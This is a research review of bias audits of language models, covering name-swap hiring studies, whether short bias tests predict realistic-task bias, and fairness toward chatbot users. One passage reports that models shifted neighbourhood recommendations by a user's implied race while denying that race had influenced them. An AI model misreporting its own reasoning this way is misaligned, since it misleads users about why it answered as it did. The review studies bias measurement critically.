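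Gao et al. and Gaebler et al. suggest that the cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model's answers after its initial training on a large body of text. Developers may have tried to remove a bias against women and minorities and gone too far. This would explain why several models favour both Black and female names. It fits less well with Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest advantage for women in the audit but no clear racial gap. None of these hiring studies tested the explanation by auditing the same model before and after post-training.

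### Different wording

Neutral rewording is the least supported explanation. Gaebler and colleagues produced four new versions of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back. The new versions used "educator" for "teacher" and "suitability" for "fit", but made the same request. GPT-3.5's preferences varied only slightly more than expected by chance. They also persisted when the prompt told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination. If changing a few words were enough to reverse the bias, at least one of these changes should have done so.

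Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* takes this stability as a sign that the disparities come from training rather than the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-3.5, the only model tested with the reworded prompts, favoured White and male names when Gao and colleagues asked it for yes-or-no decisions about other jobs.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that changing the wording had little effect. When they told the models, in Japanese, to ignore names and gender completely, the advantage for women fell by 0.023 points (95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021). When they removed the names instead, the advantage almost disappeared.

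White names had a significant advantage with only one of the three prompts that Armstrong and colleagues used, but this doesn't show that wording alone changes the result. The prompts also differed in task, since rating a résumé is a different request from deciding whether to hire someone, and the rating prompt was the worst at separating suitable applicants from unsuitable ones in a pilot test. Nor does a significant result with one prompt and a non-significant result with another establish that the two differ. The gap could be 0.9 points under the first and 0.5 under the second, for example. A direct test would compare the gaps.

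### Conflicts that remain

Several conflicts remain because the studies changed many things at once:

| Conflict | What differed between the studies |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 rated White names higher for Armstrong and colleagues, but minority applicants higher for Gaebler and colleagues | Version, names, jobs, number of résumés, rating scale, and whether the model wrote a summary first |
| GPT-3.5 favoured men for Gao and colleagues, but women for An, Huang and colleagues | Answer format, job details, and how the researchers built the résumés |
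| Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap for Gao and colleagues, but favoured women for Hoffstedde and colleagues | Answer format, language, jobs and résumés |
| Most models chose men for Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, but all 22 chose women more often for Rozado | Models, job advertisements, and whether the models saw CVs |

The last of these is especially puzzling because both studies made models choose between a man and a woman. Rozado supplied two full CVs, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi described the candidates only as equally qualified. With no CVs to compare, a model may rely more on whether it associates the job with men or women. This is only a guess, since the two studies also tested different models, which could explain the disagreement too.

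The cause of the first conflict would be the easiest to narrow down. Researchers could run the ten résumés from Armstrong and colleagues through the prompt from Gaebler and colleagues, and the teaching applications through the simpler rating prompt, using one version of GPT-3.5 and one set of names. If the favoured group changed with the prompt, the task would be the likely cause. If it changed with the applications, the cause would lie in the applicants or the jobs. If neither made a difference, the names and the model version would remain as possible causes.

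## Whether short artificial tests predict bias in longer realistic tasks

Karvonen and Marks showed that adding a company description to the prompt can produce a racial gap in a model that looked fair with a simpler prompt, so a short test can miss bias that appears in use. Such a test could still be useful for comparing models if the models that do badly on it also do badly in realistic tasks. Developers have often assumed that they do. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that Google and Anthropic both presented lower scores on BBQ, the multiple-choice benchmark, as a sign that their new models were less biased than earlier ones.

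### Bias in representations and bias in applications

Researchers first studied this question with word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. The usual bias test, WEAT, can check, for example, whether words for men are closer to career words than words for women are. Many researchers assumed that less biased embeddings would lead to less biased applications.

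In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption. They trained embeddings in English and Spanish and built systems on them. Some systems detected hate speech, and others worked out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". They measured bias in the embeddings and in the systems, then altered the embeddings to make them more or less biased and measured both again.

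An earlier study of hundreds of trained models found that word embeddings' scores on a bias test, WEAT, did not consistently correlate with bias in the tasks that used the embeddings. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, where both the test and the task used words for careers, but it appeared with only one of the two kinds of embedding. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis after matching the test's words to the task's. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even when an embedding had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's performance could still differ by gender by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

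Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues' *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) found a similar pattern in 19 early language models, such as BERT and GPT-2. Few of the correlations between bias in the models and bias in their applications were positive and significant. The correlation sometimes rose when the two measures covered similar content. Gender results from an association test that used pleasant and unpleasant words had a correlation of 0.21 with gender differences in how toxic the models' writing was. When the researchers replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation rose to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a bias measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application lost almost all of that correlation (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed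 it on different text.

Many bias tests make this kind of matching difficult because their purpose is unclear. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) reviewed 90 tests from 77 papers. They could not tell what bias 11% of the tests were meant to measure, or how an ideal model would behave on 22% of them. One test had models fill in the country in "People who came from [country] are pirates". It is unclear whether an unbiased model should name every country equally often or name landlocked countries such as Austria less often. The reviewers also found that 68% of the tests examined only a general-purpose model, with no particular application in mind, and they knew of no study showing a clear link between such results and bias in generated text.

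### Trick tests and RUTEd evaluations

Lum and colleagues examined whether bias on short, contrived tests, which they call trick tests, predicts bias in realistic use. They compared one trick test with RUTEd evaluations (pronounced "rooted"), short for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects.

The trick test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", such as "carpenter is", and records the probability of each possible next word. The researchers added up the probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and of 11 female words, such as "she" and "girl". They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

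The three realistic tasks used the same occupations:

- **Bedtime stories:** write a story about a child who grows up to have the occupation
- **User personas:** write a short profile of someone in the occupation who uses an AI product, of the kind that product designers use
- **Language exercises:** write a simple paragraph about someone in the occupation for a person learning English

Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns. They then calculated three measures for every task:

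neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a)

*O* is the number of occupations, and p_m and p_f are the male and female shares for one occupation. The share for the gender that makes up most of that occupation's workers is p_s, and the share for the other gender is p_a. A higher neutrality score means a less even balance, despite the score's name.

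Suppose that after "carpenter is" a model gives the male words a total probability of 0.3% and the female words 0.1%. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, a difference of 0.5. Most carpenters are men, so carpenter adds 0.5 to each of the three sums (neutrality, skew and stereotype). If the shares for "nurse is" are reversed, nurse adds 0.5 to neutrality and stereotype but −0.5 to skew. Averaged over these two jobs, the model has a skew of zero and a stereotype score of 0.5. In the story task, if 24 of 30 stories about a future carpenter feature boys, the male share is 0.8 and the difference is 0.6.

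Lum and colleagues ranked seven models on each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Trick test compared with | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

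The nine correlations averaged 0.12. Bias in one realistic task barely predicted bias in another either. Averaged over the three measures, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. Lum and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in the setting where they plan to use a model.

### How much seven models can show

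These results are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only seven models. GPT-4 and Mixtral were included only in the comparisons between realistic tasks, since their providers did not reveal next-word probabilities. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. A single measured correlation of 0.12 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Averaging nine correlations narrows that range only a little, because all nine come from the same seven models.

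The seven models also come from only two families, with three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, so a general difference between the families could create or hide a correlation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives an example with 24 reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Models with higher scores on a standard benchmark avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often. But when the researchers compared models only within the same family, the correlations for race and religion both fell to almost zero.

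Lum and colleagues also checked whether the trick test would lead a developer to the right model. On each of the three measures, they compared the model that the trick test rated least biased with the least biased model in each realistic task. None of the nine comparisons matched. If every choice were random and independent, the probability of no match would be

(6/7)⁹ ≈ 0.25

Chance alone would therefore produce this result about a quarter of the time, so it isn't evidence that the trick test does worse than chance. It does count against the test being good at picking the right model, because a test that picked correctly half the time would miss all nine only about 0.2% of the time, again assuming independence.

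Another problem is that, for skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues counted the lowest score as the least biased, even if it was negative. By that rule, a model that wrote almost entirely about women would rank as less biased than one that wrote about men and women equally.

Noise in the measures may have lowered the correlations too. Neutrality ignores the direction of a difference, so chance variation can only push an even-handed model's score up. A model that was equally likely to write about a man or a woman would score about 0.14 with 30 texts per occupation, the number for Llama 2, and about 0.10 with 64, the number for Flan-PaLM. In a check on the Llama 2 models, the trick test's results also varied more between ten wordings than those of the realistic tasks did. An unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything:

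measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between bias in a short test and bias in a longer task were 0.8, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, the measured correlation would be only 0.48. Averaging the short test's results over many wordings could then make it a better predictor.

Lum and colleagues are right that nobody has yet justified using trick tests as a substitute for realistic ones. But seven models are too few to establish their stronger claim that standard benchmarks do not predict the results of realistic tests.

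The tasks differ in more than length. In the trick test, the model writes no text, and few of the test's 22 words would naturally follow "carpenter is", so the scores may depend on a tiny part of the model's predictions. The realistic tasks are closer to actual use, but Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and did not study any parents, designers or language learners, so they did not measure tangible effects.

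### Predicting which occupations lean male

A test that can't tell which model is more biased might still show where a particular model is biased. The appendix to the paper has relevant data on the three Llama 2 models. Lum and colleagues averaged each test over ten wordings and calculated the correlation across the 40 occupations, separately for each model:

| Trick test compared with | Skew | Stereotype | Neutrality |
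|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | 0.34 to 0.51 | −0.65 to −0.20 | −0.34 to 0.29 |
| Personas | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
| Language exercises | 0.46 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.27 |

All nine correlations for skew are statistically significant, since the threshold with 40 occupations is about 0.31. If a Llama 2 model leaned towards men for an occupation in the trick test, it also tended to do so in its stories, profiles and exercises.

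The stereotype correlations are higher but harder to interpret, because a general lean towards one gender can produce them. If both tests gave a male share of 80% for every occupation, every mostly male occupation would get a stereotype score of 0.6 and every mostly female one −0.6, in both tests. The scores would correlate perfectly, even though the male share was the same for carpenters as for housekeepers. If one test leaned towards men and the other towards women, the correlation would be negative, which may be what happened with bedtime stories.

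Lum and colleagues describe the correlations across occupations as mostly close to zero, which is fair for the full set of results. That set includes comparisons between a single wording of one test and a ten-wording average of the other, which gave much lower correlations, some of them negative. The reason is unclear, since averaging should reduce noise, so someone should check these figures before relying on them.

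### Word associations and decisions in GPT-4

The best-known evidence that short tests predict decisions comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect social groups with certain ideas. They gave a model a list of words and had it write one of two group labels, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each word, instead of timing its responses.

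In one answer, GPT-4 put "girl" next to seven school subjects, five of them arts or humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them sciences. The bias score adds the stereotyped share for each label and subtracts 1:

bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found a significant lean on 19. GPT-4 was among the biased models, although it had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions on BBQ. So two short tests can give very different impressions of the same model.

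The researchers then wrote a decision task to match each association test. After the word test about women, men and careers, for example, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7 (95% interval 2.1 to 3.4). The paper calls this an increase in the "chance", but 2.7 is an odds ratio, so a model that made the stereotyped choice 50% of the time with a score of 0 would make it about 73% of the time with a score of 1.

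This analysis has three weaknesses as evidence about real use:

- GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. It had already matched the names with words about weddings and offices when it chose the workshops, so it may simply have been consistent with its earlier answer.
- The figure of 2.7 comes from GPT-4 alone, although Bai and colleagues also found that associations predicted decisions in Llama 3 8B. Both analyses compare answers within one model, so they don't show that models with stronger associations make more biased decisions. Across the eight models, the larger ones tended to have stronger associations, but decision bias seemed unrelated to size.
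- The decision task closely copies the association test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that bias tests will predict decisions better if researchers design them to resemble those decisions.

The model also had to assign two people to two roles, which employers rarely ask of screening software. When GPT-4 considered one person and answered yes or no, its decisions were less biased overall, but it still said "yes" to unfavourable assignments more often for marginalised groups (85%) than for other groups (59%). For favourable assignments, the rates were similar (97% and 93%). *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) also found that comparison matters, since step-by-step reasoning strengthened bias when models compared groups but had little effect when they judged groups separately.

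Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) report an even closer match using *RPAM*, a method that measures associations from next-word probabilities. They measured how strongly Mistral 7B Instruct associated each of 399 words with pleasant rather than unpleasant words, then had the model rate each word's pleasantness. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.73. But most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is very close to what the association test already measures. The result shows that probabilities can predict what a model writes, but it doesn't show whether they can predict how a model treats applicants.

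### Strong associations with almost no gap in decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* provides the most direct test with recent models. Unlike the studies by Lum and Bai, it used an identity-swap audit to measure decisions. It tested eight models with Chilean surnames: ten that research links to Santiago's elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones to check that the models were not just reacting to unusual names.

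In the association test, each model divided 100 points among universities or schools of different status, according to how likely someone with a given surname was to have studied at each. In the decision test, the models scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the applicant's name.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames over common ones | Decision gap in standard deviations (positive favours elite surnames) | Gap above 0.10 ruled out? |
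|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The correlation between the association results and the decision gaps was 0.20 when the gaps were measured in score points, but about −0.19 when they were measured in standard deviations, as in the table. With only eight models, neither correlation is strong evidence of a relationship. The decision gaps were also small and varied little between models, so there was hardly any difference for the association test to predict.

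The equivalence tests are better evidence. Gemini and Claude strongly associated elite surnames with prestigious schools, yet the surname made almost no difference to their scores. This shows that a strong association does not always affect decisions. When Gemini was allowed to say that a surname was not enough to go on, it still inferred high status from every elite surname and declined to guess for all the others. Its association, at least, was therefore not just a result of being forced to answer.

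The decision task may have left little room for a surname to matter, because each application listed four kinds of relevant evidence and the main prompts told the models how much weight to give each one. Even when the prompts left out the weights, the gaps between elite and common surnames were not significant after correction for the number of tests. But the applications were short and artificial, so a longer task with vaguer criteria could give a different result.

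### What this means for identity-swap audits

The correlations look inconsistent until they are sorted by what each study compared:

| Study | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | Seven models | Correlations from −0.39 to 0.57 |
| *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* | Eight models | Correlation of 0.20 or −0.19, depending on the units of the decision gap |
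| Lum and colleagues | 40 occupations within each Llama 2 model | Correlations from 0.33 to 0.66 for skew |
| Hodel and colleagues | 399 words within one model | Correlation of 0.73 |
| Bai and colleagues | Prompts within GPT-4 | Odds of a stereotyped decision 2.7 times as high per point |

The positive results all come from comparisons within a single model, and most used a short test that closely resembled the longer task. None of these studies establishes that a short test reliably shows which of two models is less biased, although developers and buyers tend to use benchmark scores to make that comparison.

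Lum and colleagues' results apply to identity-swap audits only by analogy. They measured the gender of characters that a model invented, and never changed the identity of a user or applicant. They also tested no model newer than early 2024. In a short identity-swap audit, the model already makes a decision about a person, so the audit should predict a realistic hiring decision better than completions of "carpenter is" predict the gender of characters in a bedtime story. The strong correlation between synthetic and real texts in the entity-based framework mentioned earlier gives this expectation some support, but Karvonen and Marks's results with company descriptions are evidence against relying on it.

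A direct test would run the same models on a short identity-swap audit and a realistic version of the same task. Researchers would need about 30 models, preferably from many families, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results.

*Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) argues that realistic tests built for one application are poorly suited to comparing many models. As a compromise, it proposed a somewhat realistic language task that works with any model, but found that this gave significantly different results from a probability test using the same definitions of bias. An employer choosing a model for one screening task doesn't need a general test and can run the identity swap on the prompts and job descriptions it plans to use.

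## Disparities measured in real and realistic conversations

In most of the audits so far, the model judged someone other than the user, such as a job applicant. But people also use chatbots for themselves. Lakisha, for example, could ask a chatbot to help her prepare for her interview at the furniture shop. The identity signal then describes the user, and the answer is free text. Disparities could appear in the answer's accuracy, thoroughness, tone or suggestions, or in whether the model agrees to help.

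Users sometimes want a chatbot to take their identity into account, as when Lakisha asks about professional networks for Black women. But if she asks only for practice questions, and the chatbot gives her easier ones than it gives Emily because it has stored her name, she gets worse service. An auditor of conversations therefore has to decide whether a difference does harm, which is harder than comparing acceptance rates.

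### Replaying real requests under different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examines fairness towards the person using a chatbot, which it calls first-person fairness. The OpenAI team audited six of the company's models on real requests to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers could therefore take a real request and generate new answers as if the user had a different name.

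The researchers used 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, from late 2023 to early January 2024. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next. A language model sorted requests into 66 common tasks, such as debugging code or writing a story. These tasks covered only about 30% of requests, so they also tested a random sample of all chats.

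In one example from a public dataset, a user asks for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT suggested each kind of project depended on the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". So a trivial rewording can also change the result of an audit based on real requests, at least for a single request.

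The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge. They gave it a request and two answers, one generated under a woman's name and one under a man's, without telling it which was which. It then chose whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers told the judge which answer went to whom. It called nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the labels.

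Because a chatbot's answers vary, some pairs will look like stereotypes by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the pairs that went the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to 70% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. In a random pair of one woman and one man, the chance that she gets education and he gets engineering, which matches the stereotype, is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. The net rate is the difference, 30%, which is also the gap between 70% and 40%. If names made no difference, the two shares would be equal and the net rate would be zero.

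### How often the answers followed stereotypes

In random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Open-ended writing tasks had the highest rates. For stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were generally lower for race than for gender. Travel was an exception, partly because a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

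An average of 0.1% could mean that one request in 1,000 gets completely different answers by gender, or that one in 100 has a gap of 10 percentage points. Many requests leave no room for a stereotype, so the average over all chats is a poor guide to the gap on tasks that do leave room for one.

GPT-4o also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The differences were below 0.1% for gender and at most 0.15% for race, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence that names had little effect on average quality, as far as GPT-4o could judge it.

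Differences in style were also small. The judge picked the answer written for a woman's name as having simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only moderately with the judge about which answers were simpler, so users might not notice a difference this slight.

How the name reached the model mattered more. It could come from Memory, where ChatGPT records facts from past chats, or from Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes. For GPT-4o mini, stereotyping was roughly twice as common with Memory as with Custom Instructions, although the same tasks had the highest rates in both. With Custom Instructions, the model also receives a hidden note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the lower rate.

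Stating a gender in the profile ("I'm a woman. I live in Canada.") produced lower ratings than female names did. But the researchers compared stated women with users who gave no gender, and female names with male names. Comparing women with users who gave no gender would probably show a smaller difference than comparing women with men, however gender was signalled.

Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. When asked "What is 44:4" before this stage, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and one named Anthony about genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. In a selection of tasks with noticeable bias, stereotyping rates were about 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence that later training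 can reduce stereotyping in conversation, but it doesn't show whether the same training caused newer models to favour women and Black applicants in hiring audits.

All six models are now old, so these rates are not estimates for current chatbots. OpenAI still uses the evaluation, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, has a section on first-person fairness.

### How well the judge agreed with people

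The low rates are only as good as the judge, so the researchers had people rate about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, with 40 raters per pair. They also tried other models as judges. The table shows the correlation between each judge's ratings and the average human rating:

| Names compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
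| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for human raters on gender but a poor one for Hispanic names. The paper concludes that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Most of the table supports this, but Llama's correlation with human ratings for Hispanic names was twice as high as GPT-4o's. That comparison used only 43 pairs, so both correlations are imprecise. Even so, a low rate of stereotyping of Hispanic users is weak evidence that such stereotyping is rare if GPT-4o was the judge.

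All these correlations probably overstate how well the judges would do on ordinary chats. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of GPT-4o's scores, including extreme ones, and extreme cases are easier to agree on. For example, when a user asked for a new surname, ChatGPT suggested Nguyen to Quoc and Smith to Clay, and both GPT-4o and the human raters rated the pair as a harmful stereotype. Their ratings differed on two similar biographies of a book lover, one written with "her" for Kimberly and one with "his" for James. GPT-4o rated that pair 0.94 out of 1 for harmful stereotyping, while the human raters gave it 0.10.

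GPT-4o was also judging models from its own company, which could share its blind spots. Llama and Claude gave similar results as judges, which makes this less of a worry for gender, but all three could miss the same stereotype. A judge may also respond to features unrelated to stereotypes, such as an answer's length.

### Identity from an earlier conversation

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that information about a user other than their name probably affects the answers too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used whole conversations to signal the user's identity. The 8,011 conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics and then chatted with various models.

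The researchers put each conversation in front of each of 534 fixed questions about health, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. One question was whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. This made over four million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The earlier conversations were realistic, but the answers were not, because the models could reply only with yes, no or a number.

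In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. If identity made no difference, the answers to about 5% of questions would differ significantly by chance.

The differences were much smaller than that figure suggests. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by race and gender were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, enough to move a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues had chosen versions of the medical and legal questions on which the models were most uncertain, where a small influence changes the answers most.

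No group did better across all tasks. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, but were more likely to tell most of the non-White groups to seek medical care. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The two models' biases across demographic groups tended to point the same way in medical advice (correlation 0.68) and in opposite directions in legal information (−0.52).

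Kearney and colleagues attribute these differences to the way people write, but their experiment can't separate writing style from subject matter. They controlled for whether a participant was chatting freely, discussing values or discussing something controversial, but not for the specific topic. In the tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, topic was generally the better predictor of advice. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright.

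Nationality is another problem, since the vast majority of Black participants were from Africa. When Tonneau and colleagues reused the questions with conversations from Americans only, they found little or no average difference between Black and White users. They also tested different models, so nationality may not fully explain the different result.

### Recommendations that follow the user's race

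A recommendation has no single right answer, so it is harder to tell good tailoring from stereotyping. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven models about 120,000 computer-generated requests for suggestions of universities, or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of race. Others used a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or stated the supposed user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black".

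The researchers looked up what share of each recommended place's residents or students were of the user's race. They then asked the model whether race had influenced its suggestions. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users:

| Model | No sign of race in the request | Sign of race, model did not acknowledge its influence | Sign of race, model acknowledged its influence |
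|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 15.1% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The models usually acknowledged the influence of race when a Black user had stated their race, and rarely did so otherwise. The last column therefore mostly reflects stated race, which could be a request for tailored suggestions. The middle column mostly reflects hints. Although the hints were not requests for tailored suggestions, they still raised the share of Black residents by about 2 to 6.5 percentage points, and a user who asked whether race had influenced the suggestions would have got a misleading answer.

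Kantharuban and colleagues probably found larger effects than most users would experience. They built their lists of hints by prompting each model for its associations with each race, so they used the hints most likely to change its responses. Dialect alone had little effect. A reference to volunteering or food may also reveal a real preference, which a model could reasonably use without relying on race.

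Even tailoring that a user has asked for can be poor. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods, which held 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested held more than half of those residents.

White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so the models' default answers, given when race was left out of the request, already resembled those for White users. An auditor who treats these default answers as a neutral, fair standard would miss this.

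### What conversation logs leave out

Logs of ordinary chats rarely record who the user is. OpenAI had real requests but had to add the names itself, so its study didn't compare how real groups of users were treated. PRISM does record identity, but its participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial topic in many of the conversations.

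Even when a log identifies its users, a simple comparison between groups can still mislead, because the groups may ask for different things. Suppose a chatbot fully answers 90% of coding questions and 70% of health questions, whoever asks. If 70% of men's questions are about coding and 30% are about health, and the shares are reversed for women, men get full answers 84% of the time and women 76%. The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in what they asked.

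Replaying the same request under two names removes this problem, but it also removes any disparity that comes from how people write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) is designed to vary the writing style while keeping the substance the same. It takes real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and has language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, for people of different ages, places, education and income, with an instruction to preserve every fact. However, a model's imitation of how a poor or rural person writes may itself be a stereotype.

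Rare harms also need very large samples. If 0.1% of pairs match a harmful stereotype, an auditor who checks 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of finding none. Suppose another 0.01% of pairs reverse the stereotype, so that the net rate is 0.09%. With *F* and *R* for the two shares and *n* for the number of independent pairs, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √((F + R) / n)

The auditor would need about 106,000 pairs to estimate the net rate to within 0.02 percentage points. People can't read that many, which is why OpenAI used a model as the judge. Few outsiders have access to logs on this scale, and OpenAI can't share its own for privacy reasons. But it published the hidden text that surrounds a user's profile, so other researchers can run the same test on public requests.

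### Comparing controlled prompts with conversations

Eloundou and colleagues argue that audits of decisions can't replace audits of conversations. They mixed 18,900 decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues with 18,900 random ChatGPT requests and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups by similarity. It put 99.7% in the expected group. But the decision prompts all came from 70 scenarios with a similar format, so they would form their own group anyway. The result is a good reason to test conversations directly, but it doesn't show that a model's biases in the two settings are unrelated.

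Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, used both controlled prompts and real conversations. They had ten Chinese models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" or "They are", and compared how positive, negative or toxic the completions were. Most models were more positive about "we" and more negative about "they", though many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. The study did not examine the user's identity.

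They then looked for the same pattern in 4,079 Chinese sentences containing "we" or "they" from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's sentences showed the pattern clearly, with odds ratios about twice those of the users' sentences, which were close to neutral.

These results do not confirm those of the first experiment, because the WildChat answers came from OpenAI's models and not from any of the ten Chinese models. About 85% of the sentences were from chats with GPT-3.5. The content of the sentences was also not controlled. If people often asked for advertising copy about "we" and news summaries about "they", the "we" sentences would sound more positive whatever the model's bias. Only 493 of the sentences came from users, so the neutral result for users is imprecise. Liu and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory.

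Neither these studies nor the comparison by Lum and colleagues tested the same models on both a short hiring audit and real conversations, so they don't show whether a model with no gap in such an audit also helps its own users equally well.

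## How to design an audit whose conclusion extends beyond one prompt

An audit of one prompt measures the gap for that prompt, but employers edit their prompts. If the furniture shop wants a conclusion that still holds after the next edit, the auditor has to sample prompts as well as résumés.

### How much the choice of prompts adds to the uncertainty

Suppose an auditor measures the gap with prompt template *t*, answer format *f* and surrounding context *c*. A simple model of the result is

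gap = μ + T_t + F_f + C_c + I_tfc + e

Here μ is the average gap over all the templates, formats and contexts that the conclusion should cover. T_t is how far template *t* moves the gap from that average, and F_f and C_c are the same for the format and the context. I_tfc is the extra effect of particular combinations, such as a company description that matters only when the model must answer yes or no. Chance variation from the particular résumés and from randomness in the answers is *e*, the only term that shrinks when résumés are added.

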